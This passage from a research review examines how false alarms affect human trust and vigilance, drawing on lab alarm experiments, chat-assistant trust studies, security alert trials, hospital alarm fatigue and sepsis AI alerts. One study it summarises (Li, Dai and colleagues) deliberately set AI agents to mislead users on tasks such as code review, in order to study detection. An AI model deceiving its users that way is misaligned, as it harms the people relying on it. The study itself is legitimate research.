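The students who got false alarms mostly responded late rather than not at all. They still reported 93% of the failures their alarm signaled, but took 1.69 seconds on average, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alarm. Students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds in the corresponding trials. In about a third of the trials with a false alarm, students reported a failure that had not happened. Overall, they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no alarm.

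They also controlled the ball less well before any alarm sounded. Their average error was 243 on the experiment's scale, compared with 131 or less for the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students relied less on the alarm's silence and kept watching the gauge, even though their alarm never missed a failure.

The researchers offer several explanations. False alarms are easy to notice, so people may conclude that the whole system is poor. People may also look at the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alarm faster. The second explanation seems quite likely here because the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always within the first 12 seconds, which gave students good reason to look early. A developer whose assistant warns about 6% of code changes has much less reason to do so, and the experiment may therefore exaggerate how far false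 warnings would weaken a developer's reliance on silence.

Manzey and colleagues found no such effect. In their first experiment, students whose green lights were right at least 86% of the time relied on them almost completely, whether 10% or 50% of the red lights were right. These students had seen both percentages in a table, which may have helped them judge the two lights separately. But participants in an experiment by Schuler also adjusted separately to warnings and silence, by learning from feedback after each trial.

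Wiczorek and Meyer's results suggest that perceived danger matters too. In the cancer version of their task, students whose aid gave many false alarms often took a second look after both "target" and "no target" opinions. In the tissue version, they took few second looks after either. False security warnings may therefore be more likely to weaken reliance than false warnings about, say, code style.

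Lowering an alarm's threshold can cause more false alarms but fewer misses, which makes its silence more trustworthy. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, gave student pilots a steering task and a display that warned of approaching aircraft. In one experiment, the system produced 10 false alerts and 10 misses among 80 aircraft. In another, with a lower alert threshold, it produced 16 false alerts and 4 misses. With the lower threshold, the pilots complied less with the alerts but steered better. The researchers had expected this, because pilots who trust the system's silence can spend less time watching the traffic display.

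If an AI assistant gives false warnings because it misreads code, rather than because its threshold for warning is low, it may miss as many flaws as an assistant that gives fewer false warnings. Developers usually can't tell which is the cause.

People may react more strongly to misses than to false alarms when they can check for themselves. In the second plant experiment, students almost never checked the green lights when these were right 98% of the time, but checked about 40% of them when they were right 93% of the time. A developer who learns that the assistant missed even a few flaws might therefore read much more code themselves.

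### Needless alarms that make sense

Most of these experiments treat all false alarms alike. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested whether being able to see what set off an alarm changes its effect. In their experiment, 64 people each drove in a simulator for about 27 minutes. Each driver encountered 12 harmless events, such as a parked vehicle adjusting its position or a large one drifting briefly into the driver's lane, and five dangerous events that required braking or steering to avoid a crash.

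A quarter of the drivers had no warning system, and another quarter had one that sounded only at the dangerous events. For a third group, the alarm also sounded at the 12 harmless events. These were nuisance warnings, because drivers could see the cause but did not need to act. For the remaining drivers, the 12 extra alarms were unfounded. They sounded 100 metres before or after the harmless events, so they seemed to have no cause. Both flawed systems had a predictive value of 0.29, because 5 of each system's 17 alarms were accurate.

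Drivers braked for 82% of the nuisance alarms and 35% of the unfounded ones. These rates are not quite comparable, because a vehicle drifting into the lane is a reason to brake even without an alarm. Responses to the later, accurate alarms are a better comparison, because all drivers then faced the same danger. In the four dangerous events that developed gradually, drivers who had heard nuisance alarms braked more often than any other group, including those with the accurate system. Drivers who had heard unfounded alarms slowed down less and swerved more, much like drivers with no warning system.

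Trust followed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, drivers rated the system with nuisance alarms 3.8 on average, the accurate system 3.3 and the system with unfounded alarms 2.5. Predictive value alone therefore can't determine how people treat an alarm. Lees and Lee suggest that nuisance alarms help drivers understand how the system works, while alarms without a visible cause do not.

The experiment had only 16 people in each group. The groups did not differ in the fifth dangerous event, when a parked car suddenly pulled out, and crashes were rare in every group. Lees and Lee expect that drivers could come to find nuisance alarms annoying after longer use.

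Some of an AI assistant's unfounded warnings may resemble these nuisance alarms. The developer at the web shop could see what had prompted the injection report, because the customer's text did go to the database. A warning about a function that does not exist would be harder to understand and would probably reduce trust more.

Drivers in Lees and Lee's experiment could see the other vehicle for themselves, whereas an AI assistant may also give a false explanation of what caused its warning. This might reduce trust more than an unexplained alarm would, but the experiment did not test it.

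### An experiment with security alerts

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, came closest to testing the kind of warning that an AI security tool gives. Their participants, mostly students, acted as junior security analysts and used a written guide to decide whether to escalate each of 50 alerts to a senior analyst. The alerts were about "impossible travel", in which someone logs in to the same account from two distant cities within a short time, such as Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. This could be an attack, but the user might also be connecting through a VPN, which can make them appear to be somewhere else.

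The researchers analysed results from 51 people. Half the alerts were false for 25 of them, and 86% (43 out of 50) were false for the other 26. Median precision, the share of escalated alerts that were real attacks, was 0.80 in the group with 50% false alerts. In the group with 86% false alerts, it was 0.33, and participants took about 40% longer. The share of real attacks that participants escalated did not differ significantly between the groups, with medians of 0.83 and 0.86.

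Precision would have fallen even if both groups had judged equally well, so the fall does not by itself show that false alerts damaged people's judgement. Participants with 50% false alerts escalated 78% of the real attacks on average and, going by their precision, about 20% of the false alerts. At these rates, someone who received 7 real attacks and 43 false alerts would escalate about 5.5 real attacks and 8.6 false alerts, which gives a precision of 0.39. The group that faced this mix had an average precision of 0.42 and a median of 0.33.

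Most of the drop is therefore the base-rate effect, here in people rather than detectors. Analysts in the two groups made the correct decision an average of 75% and 76% of the time, which supports this reading. False alerts still waste the senior analysts' time, but the experiment gives little evidence that these alerts made the junior analysts worse at telling attacks from harmless logins.

The other two results are also uncertain. The master's thesis *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019) appears to describe the same experiment, because the number of people analysed and their average times match. Roden writes that he mistakenly put all 20 students from one class in the group with 50% false alerts. People who had volunteered on their own worked more slowly than the rest, and most of them were in the other group. The 40% difference in time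 may therefore partly reflect who was in each group.

The thesis also counts fewer of the alerts as real attacks, which changes the averages considerably:

| | Real and false alerts | Share of real attacks escalated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layman and Roden, fewer false alerts | 25 and 25 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Layman and Roden, more false alerts | 7 and 43 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Roden, fewer false alerts | 25 and 25 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
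| Roden, more false alerts | 2 and 48 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

By the thesis's count, people who saw more false alerts caught almost every attack and did better than the other group, but by the later count they did somewhat worse on average. There were so few real attacks that judging a handful of alerts differently reversed the result. The finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that false alerts don't cause analysts to miss attacks.

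The experiment was also not designed to let people lose trust through experience, because participants did not know how reliable the alerts were and nobody told them whether their decisions were right. Escalating was also easy, and one participant in the group with more false alerts described escalating many doubtful cases "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". Someone who had to investigate each case alone might have been less cautious.

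Layman and Roden summarise two earlier security experiments that give more reason for concern. Dutt and colleagues (2012) trained some people on events of which 52% were threats, and others on events of which 12% were. Everyone then judged alerts of which 32% were real. Those who had trained with fewer threats caught a smaller share of the real ones and mistook more harmless ones for threats. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found that people were worse at spotting malicious emails when these were rare, although in Layman and Roden's account the effect appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless. Both results could occur without any distrust of the alerts, because people may simply be worse at recognising something they rarely see.

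### Short sessions and common threats

Threats were much more common in these experiments than in most real work. At least 5% of containers in the simulated plant were faulty, and the gauge failed in half of the trials. The figures for the baggage experiment imply that roughly one bag in ten contained an explosive, if the software caught most of them. In the web shop example, only 1% of code changes have a security flaw. A developer there might go weeks without a true warning, and a one-hour session cannot show how they would treat the next one.

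The alarms also came much faster. A student in the plant whose alarm had a predictive value of 0.1 got about 42 alarms in 13 minutes, while the web shop's developers get about 59 warnings in a year. Lees and Lee gave some drivers 17 alarms in 27 minutes, but cite a road test in which drivers got about one warning every 100 miles. A rapid series of false alarms is easy to notice and may lower trust faster than the same number spread over months. But an hour is too short to show what happens when checking becomes a tedious part of someone's job.

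Apart from the airport screeners, most of the people tested were students or other volunteers with little to lose. In the plant experiment, students lost two points for missing a fault, the same as for a needless rework. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them too willing to ignore alarms, because misses are often much more harmful in real life. They also note that students may have been too willing to obey alarms because doing so took only a click or two. By contrast, a developer who accepts a false injection report may spend an afternoon rewriting a safe query.

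## User studies of trust in chat assistants that make mistakes

People who learn that an alarm is often wrong usually change how they respond to it, but users of chat assistants often keep trusting one that has misled them. This difference seems to come mostly from whether people find out about the mistakes.

### When people learn that the assistant was wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After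 each conversation, the student answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.

When the always-wrong advisor disagreed with students, it persuaded 56% of them in the first conversation but only 35% in the fourth. The fifth conversation was about a question the student had been unsure of, and the advisor always argued against the student's first answer. The always-wrong advisor still persuaded 61% of students, compared with the roughly 40% that the researchers estimated would have switched by chance.

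The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students never saw the correct answers. This time, the always-wrong advisor was as persuasive in the last conversation as the always-right one.

In the third experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of 420 students would see the correct answers. The last question was now one the student had answered correctly and confidently, and the advisor argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students the advisor persuaded in the last conversation of each experiment.

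| | Advisor right four times before | Advisor wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsure students who saw correct answers** | 95% | 61% |
| **Unsure students who did not** | 90% | 89% |
| **Confident students who saw correct answers** | 67% | 21% |
| **Confident students who did not** | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance, so four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce trust in the advisor when users received no feedback.

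Some students in the third experiment got only a one-line answer with no reasons, which is closer to an alarm than a conversation is. When these students were shown the correct answers, the share who accepted hints that were always wrong fell from 29% to 4% over the first four questions. Among students who had conversations, it fell from 61% to 42%. Conversation was more persuasive throughout, but the researchers found no clear evidence that it made people more forgiving of a bad record.

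Few real assistants are always wrong, and the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave feedback, included an advisor that was right half the time. It persuaded 55% of people in the last conversation, compared with 90% for an advisor that had always been right. Trust started high, with the model winning 83% of its first disagreements, compared with 50% for human participants in the same role. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly begin by trusting an assistant and lose that trust when they see it fail.

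Lower trust can make people reject good advice, as it does with alarms. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave 20 doctors 30 written cases to diagnose with a simulated AI adviser. The doctors saw the correct diagnosis after each case and then rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% at other times. But when their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at other times.

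These figures combine cases from all the doctors, and the more distrustful doctors contributed more of the low-trust cases. They therefore show that distrust and rejection are correlated, but not how much the AI's earlier mistakes contributed to the rejection.

### What users say and what they do

Outside the laboratory, people have to notice an assistant's mistakes for themselves. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Of the 187 who used such models, about 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% that their trust had fallen slightly and 31% that it had fallen significantly.

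Not everyone in the 49% forgave the assistant. About a third of users said they had never come across a hallucination or weren't sure, so they may have had no reason to change their minds. Others had little trust to lose, such as one who had been "very skeptical from the beginning". Some of the 31% seem to have lost trust during the survey, which showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

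The survey by Ryser and colleagues recorded what people said about their trust, not whether they used the assistant less or checked its answers more. The experiments by Jones and colleagues give reason to doubt that people did either. Students who had seen the always-wrong advisor fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most still sided with it on the next question.

People may recognize an advisor's errors without trusting it less later. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, students without feedback knew enough to resist the always-wrong advisor. When they disagreed with it, they accepted its answer 53% of the time, compared with 83% for the always-right advisor. But this made no difference to how they treated it in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to decide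 that the advisor is unreliable until someone confirms it.

A developer who gets a doubtful injection report might behave the same way. They might glance at the code, think the assistant is probably wrong and move on without confirming it, yet trust the next warning as much as before.

### Warnings about the assistant itself

Many products show users a notice that the assistant can make mistakes. These notices could make up for missing feedback, but they seem to do little unless they interrupt people.

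In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people used AI agents for everyday and professional work, such as assessing job applicants, planning travel and reviewing code. The researchers set up each agent to mislead its user, as it might if an outsider had tampered with it. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. Of those who had seen only a general notice at the start, 8.6% said yes or were unsure. The figure was 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious.

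The interrupting alert helped most when people could easily check the result. In the cover letter task, the share of participants who noticed a problem was 6% with the notice at the start and 40% with the interrupting alert. In the trip-planning task, where checking took more work, the share rose only from 8% to 15%. Technical expertise did not seem to help. In the two coding tasks, participants with advanced technical skills noticed problems less often than the others, though these groups were small.

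The exact rates are uncertain because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people but gives results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. Every task contained a deception, with no honest agents for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the alerts made people better at spotting deception or just more suspicious. It also doesn't show what happens after an alert turns out to be false.

Participants who noticed nothing wrong often said they trusted agents more after the experiment, particularly if they had seen reminders or alerts. They took these messages as a sign of a careful system, and one said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". If people interpret security warnings the same way, an unfounded warning could raise their trust in an assistant as long as they never check whether the warning is true.

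Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tracked trust during conversations instead of asking about it afterwards. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks while a hidden researcher sometimes made its answers worse. After each answer, software estimated the person's trust, mainly from whether they accepted the answer and partly from their ratings. The estimate stayed the same after 16 of 25 declines in quality, even though an on-screen score of the system's trustworthiness fell each time.

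When the software estimated that someone trusted the chatbot too much, it displayed a warning to check the output carefully because the system can make mistakes. When this warning appeared on its own, the software's estimate of the person's trust did not change on 21 of 26 occasions. But the estimate also stayed the same on 19 of the 29 occasions when the software estimated that trust was about right and displayed no warning, so the estimate may simply have been slow to change.

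Ding and colleagues say that their results describe the software, not its users. The study was small, the researchers chose when to intervene, and the formulas behind the estimate were untested. The results also don't show whether participants forgave a bad answer or never noticed it. The study is consistent with other evidence that people can keep trusting an assistant as it gets worse, but it adds little to that evidence.

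The warnings in both studies were about the assistant, whereas a security warning comes from the assistant and is about something else. The studies are still relevant, because a general reminder that the assistant makes mistakes will not make users more careful about its security claims if they ignore the reminder.

### Which pattern a security warning should follow

People in the alarm experiments often adjusted within an hour, which seems to conflict with these results. But they usually learned how reliable the alarm was, either from a table of its error rates or from feedback after each trial. When Jones and colleagues gave similar feedback about a chat advisor, its influence also fell.

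An alarm also repeats the same claim, so each mistake is evidence about the next alarm. An assistant makes many different claims, so a mistake about a historical date is weak evidence about its spreadsheet advice. This difference is probably a weaker explanation than missing feedback, because students who got feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues still applied what they learned from one question to the next, even though the questions ranged from sourdough to billiard balls.

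Usefulness may also sustain trust. An assistant that gives a false answer may still save its user hours on other tasks, whereas an alarm that is usually wrong has little else to offer. Some participants in the study by Li and colleagues said they valued an agent's help despite their security concerns. None of these studies varied an assistant's usefulness separately from its accuracy, so the size of this effect is unknown.

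A security warning shares features with both. It is a specific claim, often of a kind the assistant has made before, and someone with the right skills can check it. But the user values the assistant for other things and may not check the warning. What the user does with the warning probably determines which pattern it follows.

Suppose two developers at the web shop each get 12 injection reports, of which 2 are true. The first traces every report through the code. In the simple model of trust described earlier, their estimate of the probability that the next warning is true falls from 0.8 to about 0.35. The second accepts the assistant's proposed fix each time without investigating. The code still works, so they count each report as a flaw avoided, and their estimate rises to about 0.94. If they don't treat the reports as evidence at all, it stays at 0.8.

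The first developer is at risk of the cry-wolf effect. The second will keep rewriting safe code and may come to rely too much on the assistant. A company that measured only how many warnings its developers acted on would think the second was using the tool well.

People without technical skills will often be in the second developer's position. Someone whose assistant flags a message as a scam will probably delete it, and may not find out for weeks if it was genuine. Security analysts and software maintainers, who have to investigate what they receive, are more likely to lose trust.

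Users who are unsure may also respond differently to a chat assistant than to an alarm. Hügli and colleagues found that airport screeners often dismissed true alarms from unreliable software when they couldn't see the explosive themselves. Jones and colleagues found that students deferred more to the advisor when they were unsure. One likely reason is that the advisor gave the students an argument, while the screeners saw only a mark on an image. A developer who can't tell whether code is safe may therefore accept a well-explained false warning, even from an assistant with a poor record.

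### Whether distrust spreads

Researchers call trust component-specific when people distrust only the faulty part of a system, and system-wide when one faulty part lowers their trust in the others. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) gives the example of a driver who loses trust in a car's adaptive cruise control and then in its other automated features.

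Experiments with simulated instruments suggest that distrust of one automated aid spreads to others. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013), people watched eight gauges for failures, with a separate automated aid for each gauge. Seven of the aids were always right, and the eighth was right 70% of the time. Its errors made people depend less on the seven perfect aids too. False alarms had a larger effect than misses, making people less likely both to act on the other aids' warnings (compliance) and to assume all was well when those aids were silent (reliance).

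Telling people which aid is at fault may not stop them from judging all the aids together. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) describes a study that used four gauges and gave participants information and feedback about the aids. The information and feedback improved their performance, but they still largely trusted or distrusted the aids as a group.

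The gauge experiments give some reason to expect false injection reports to weaken responses to warnings about leaked passwords. An assistant's different kinds of security warning resemble the eight gauges, which all do the same job, because the warnings all appear in the same window and the same style. The experiments are weaker evidence about whether the developer would also stop using the assistant to write tests, because tasks as different as security reviews and email drafts are harder to judge as a group than the gauges are.

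The evidence on chat assistants is mixed. In the experiment on unrelated tasks described earlier, people's opinion of an AI partly carried over from one task to the next. But 11% of the people surveyed by Ryser and colleagues said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One said they trusted the information completely when mistakes didn't matter and only 70–80% when it had to be correct. If such people behave as they say, they might become wary of an assistant's security claims and still use it happily for drafting.

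Trust could also spread in the other direction. If an assistant writes good tests, users may trust its security warnings more than they should, which would delay the cry-wolf effect. Lopez et al. note that research on trust in systems with several parts has mostly used industrial or military settings, so it is a poor guide to how strong either effect would be in a consumer product.

### No direct test so far

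No published experiment appears to have varied how often an AI assistant gives false security warnings and then measured whether people catch a later, real threat, though several studies come close.

*Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025) tested warnings about phishing emails, some of them false, on 750 people. Two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote some of the explanations in the warnings, and people wrote the others. The study measured how often participants clicked on links and how much they trusted the warnings. Well-made AI explanations reduced susceptibility to phishing at least as well as the human ones. But the study compared styles of explanation, so it can't show how repeated false warnings affect people's response to later ones.

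*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises two earlier experiments that varied accuracy itself, though not with a chat assistant. In one, 438 students judged ten emails with the help of warnings, and the warnings' accuracy mattered more than any other feature the researchers varied. When the warnings were more accurate, students followed them more often, caught more phishing and wrongly rejected fewer genuine emails. In the other, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested detectors of phishing websites on 865 people and found that trust matched a detector's real ability better when the detector was more accurate. Better results with accurate warnings don't by themselves prove a cry-wolf effect, because people who follow better advice will make better decisions even if their vigilance stays the same.

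In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), fifteen people without security training got advice on subjects such as passwords and firewalls from a good and a bad version of a security chatbot, and the researchers recorded what they did with the advice. The sample was very small, and the bad version gave harmful advice rather than false warnings.

The closest study of everyday use is *Safety Nudges* (2026), in which people who already used ChatGPT or Claude installed a browser extension that warned them about risks in their conversations. The researchers acknowledge that the extension may give false warnings. In the second week, they asked participants about trust, but the answers may partly reflect confidence in the extension rather than in the chatbot. They say longer trials are needed to learn whether people still pay attention to useful warnings once the extension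 is no longer new.

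## Hospitals and air traffic control: alarms observed at work

Nurses and air traffic controllers work with unreliable alarms for years, and someone may die if they ignore a real one. Studies of them at work therefore avoid the short sessions and trivial penalties of laboratory experiments. But researchers usually can't choose how many false alarms each person gets, which makes it hard to tell why a response was slow.

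### Why most bedside alarms need no action

A bedside monitor takes readings from sensors on the patient, such as a clip that measures oxygen in the blood and electrodes that pick up the heartbeat. It sounds an alarm when a reading leaves a set range or the heart's rhythm looks dangerous. Nurses can't watch every patient, and a missed emergency may be fatal, so hospitals have good reason to set the alarms to sound early, but most of the resulting alarms are needless.

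Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 40 patients at a children's hospital, using up to six small cameras per room to cover the monitor, the child, and every door and window through which staff could look in. A research assistant and then a doctor judged the alarms from the video. An alarm was valid if it correctly reported the child's condition, and actionable if it was valid and staff intervened, consulted a colleague at the bedside, or should have done so.

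The table gives their results for 1,014 alarms in intensive care and 1,431 on a general ward.

| | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong about the child (unfounded)** | 24% | 61% |
| **Correct, but no action needed (nuisance)** | 63% | 38% |
| **Action needed** | 13% | 1% |

Alarm accuracy varied by sensor. On the ward, about three in four oxygen alarms were false, which can happen when a child moves and disturbs the clip. Heart-rate alarms there were 87% correct, but none of the 266 needed action.

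Many alarms also stop before anyone could reach the patient. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less.

Adult hospitals have the same problem. In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016) concluded that 74% to 99% of monitor alarms needed no action, although the figure was 64% in one adult ward they reviewed. The largest study they cover is *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* by Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), who stored all the monitor data from 461 adults in intensive care. The monitors logged over 2.5 million alarms, or roughly one per patient every 68 seconds. Even among 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a heart rhythm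 that can kill, only 0.3% needed action.

### Slower responses after more alarms

Bonafide and colleagues also timed the nurses. When an alarm of a potentially critical type sounded and no clinician was in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They then compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms the same child's equipment had produced in the previous two hours. A statistical model fitted to 647 alarms gave these typical response times:

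| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| **0–29** | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| **30–79** | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| **80 or more** | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

In both places, the differences between the first row and the other two were statistically significant, but those between the second and third rows were not.

The raw response times from the ward show that nurses slowed down for only some alarms. After 80 or more needless alarms, they answered half of the new ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But the slowest quarter of responses each took over 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes after fewer than 30 needless alarms. This looks more like nurses answering some alarms and leaving others than a general loss of attention. It could also reflect a few unusual patients, since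 only 58 of the alarms studied came after 80 or more needless ones.

Bonafide and colleagues say their result is consistent with alarm fatigue but could have other causes. They had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or how ill each child was. Slow responses may also cause needless alarms. If a nurse is busy elsewhere, a loose sensor will keep setting off the monitor until someone fixes it, and the same nurse will be late to the next alarm. A nurse who knows that one baby keeps kicking the sensor off has good reason to hurry less for that baby, even if the nurse still trusts monitors in general.

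A larger study at the same hospital, published in 2017, adjusted for several such differences. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the researchers combined monitor data with 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 children in one inpatient unit. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes and that the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to it.

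This larger, adjusted study is better evidence about wards than the 2015 one. It did not cover intensive care, where the 2015 study also found a clear association, but nobody has adjusted that result in the same way.

### Fatigue or skilled sorting

The 2017 study has been interpreted in two opposite ways, sometimes in the same article. HealthDay's headline, *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), attributes slow responses to fatigue. But the article also quotes Bonafide, the lead author, as saying of the nurses, "Their intuition was correct," and reports that they answered the 50 important alarms in about a minute on average and that no delay endangered a patient.

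The circumstances in which nurses were quick or slow mostly favour Bonafide's reading. Healio gives these median response times:

| Circumstance | If so | If not |
|---|---|---|
| **The alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm** | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| **The nurse had less than a year's experience** | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| **The child was on the complex care service** | 5.3 minutes | 11.1 minutes |
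| **An earlier alarm had needed intervention** | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| **No family member was in the room** | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes |

Nurses responded faster when an alarm was more likely to matter, or when nobody else was there to call for help. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses quickly and intuitively judge how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening. Responding by context uses a nurse's time far better than the random probability matching described earlier.

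Nurses with a single patient took 3.5 minutes to respond to an alarm, compared with 10.6 minutes for those with more than two. Responses also became slightly slower with each hour of a shift, which is consistent with fatigue.

New nurses may respond faster because years of needless alarms have not yet worn them down, or because they haven't yet learned which alarms can wait. If fatigue builds up over years, counting the alarms in the previous two hours would not detect it.

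The quick response to important alarms is also weaker evidence than it appears. With only 50 cases, the true share of dangerous delays could be as high as about 6% even if nurses had answered every alarm in time. A fast response may also make an alarm look important. A nurse who arrives within a minute finds the child still struggling and helps, but after ten minutes the child may have recovered. Reviewers in the 2015 study guarded against this by including alarms that should have led to action, but they could still have missed some.

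Evidence from adult patients suggests that the total number of alarms may matter more than how many are false. A nurse with too many alarms to answer will be late to some of them even if every alarm is true. The only other study that Paine and colleagues found on alarm load and response time was done on an adult ward. Nurses there took about 58 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. Its researchers found no link between response time and exposure to false alarms.

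Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the confirmation time for high-severity alarms, while fewer than 5 extra alarms an hour added one second for low-severity ones. Staff seem to have given priority to the alarms labelled as serious, although confirming an alarm does not prove that anyone examined the patient.

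A developer who knows which pages of the web shop outsiders can reach can sort an AI assistant's warnings in the same way. They may safely postpone a warning about an internal script and check one about the search box at once. This works less well if the assistant labels every warning critical, or if the developer doesn't know the code. The nurses' judgement also depended on knowledge that did not come from the alarm, such as what had happened to the child earlier that day.

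### Alerts that clinicians override

Software for prescribing and patient records gives written warnings, such as that two drugs interact badly or that a patient is due for a test. These resemble an AI assistant's warnings more closely than a beep does. Ancker and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, meaning they dismissed the alert and carried on. This is often the right decision, because clinicians have information about the patient that the software doesn't have.

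Ancker and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts from family clinics in and around New York to find out what makes clinicians override alerts. Clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Their acceptance rate was also about 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient within a year. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

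Repetition fits these results better than workload as an explanation, but the repetition that mattered was of the same alert for the same patient. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its later appearances for that patient, compared with 52% for those who first accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. A clinician who has already judged that a patient can safely take two drugs together has little reason to reconsider at every renewal. Many of these overrides may therefore reflect an earlier decision rather than tiredness or inattention.

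If exposure alone wore clinicians down, they should accept a new reminder less often as the months pass. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and Ancker and colleagues think many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by then. But they also describe a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

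Evidence that heavy alert loads reduce vigilance is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported larger falls in vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who got fewer than 10. According to the review, the study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and observed them at only one point in time. Nurses with more alerts may also have had harder shifts or worse alerts.

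An alert's timing can matter even when its content is useful. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it to do something else. A developer halfway through writing a function could dismiss a coding assistant's warning for the same reason. It would also help if the assistant remembered which warnings the team had dismissed, and raised each one again only when the relevant code changed.

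### AI alerts for sepsis

Hospitals have used software for years to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. When outside researchers tested the best-known early system, the Epic Sepsis Model, it detected only 33% of cases, and only 12% of its alerts were true, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025).

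Later results are better. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews four studies of sepsis alerts, all of which found faster or more complete care. In a randomized trial of 574 sepsis patients at a Thai hospital, alerts from a machine-learning model raised the share who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. Another randomized project, with 598 patients, combined an early-warning flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. These results can't show how much of the gain came from the flag and how much from the pharmacist.

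Evidence on deaths comes from studies without random assignment. TREWS, a sepsis alert system, monitored over 590,000 patients at five hospitals. Among sepsis patients it had flagged, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours. But clinicians may have responded more slowly to patients whose sepsis was harder to recognize, and those patients might have been more likely to die anyway. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (2025) describes an emergency department where the sepsis death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points after nurses began receiving alerts from a deep-learning model. Other changes in care over the same period could have contributed.

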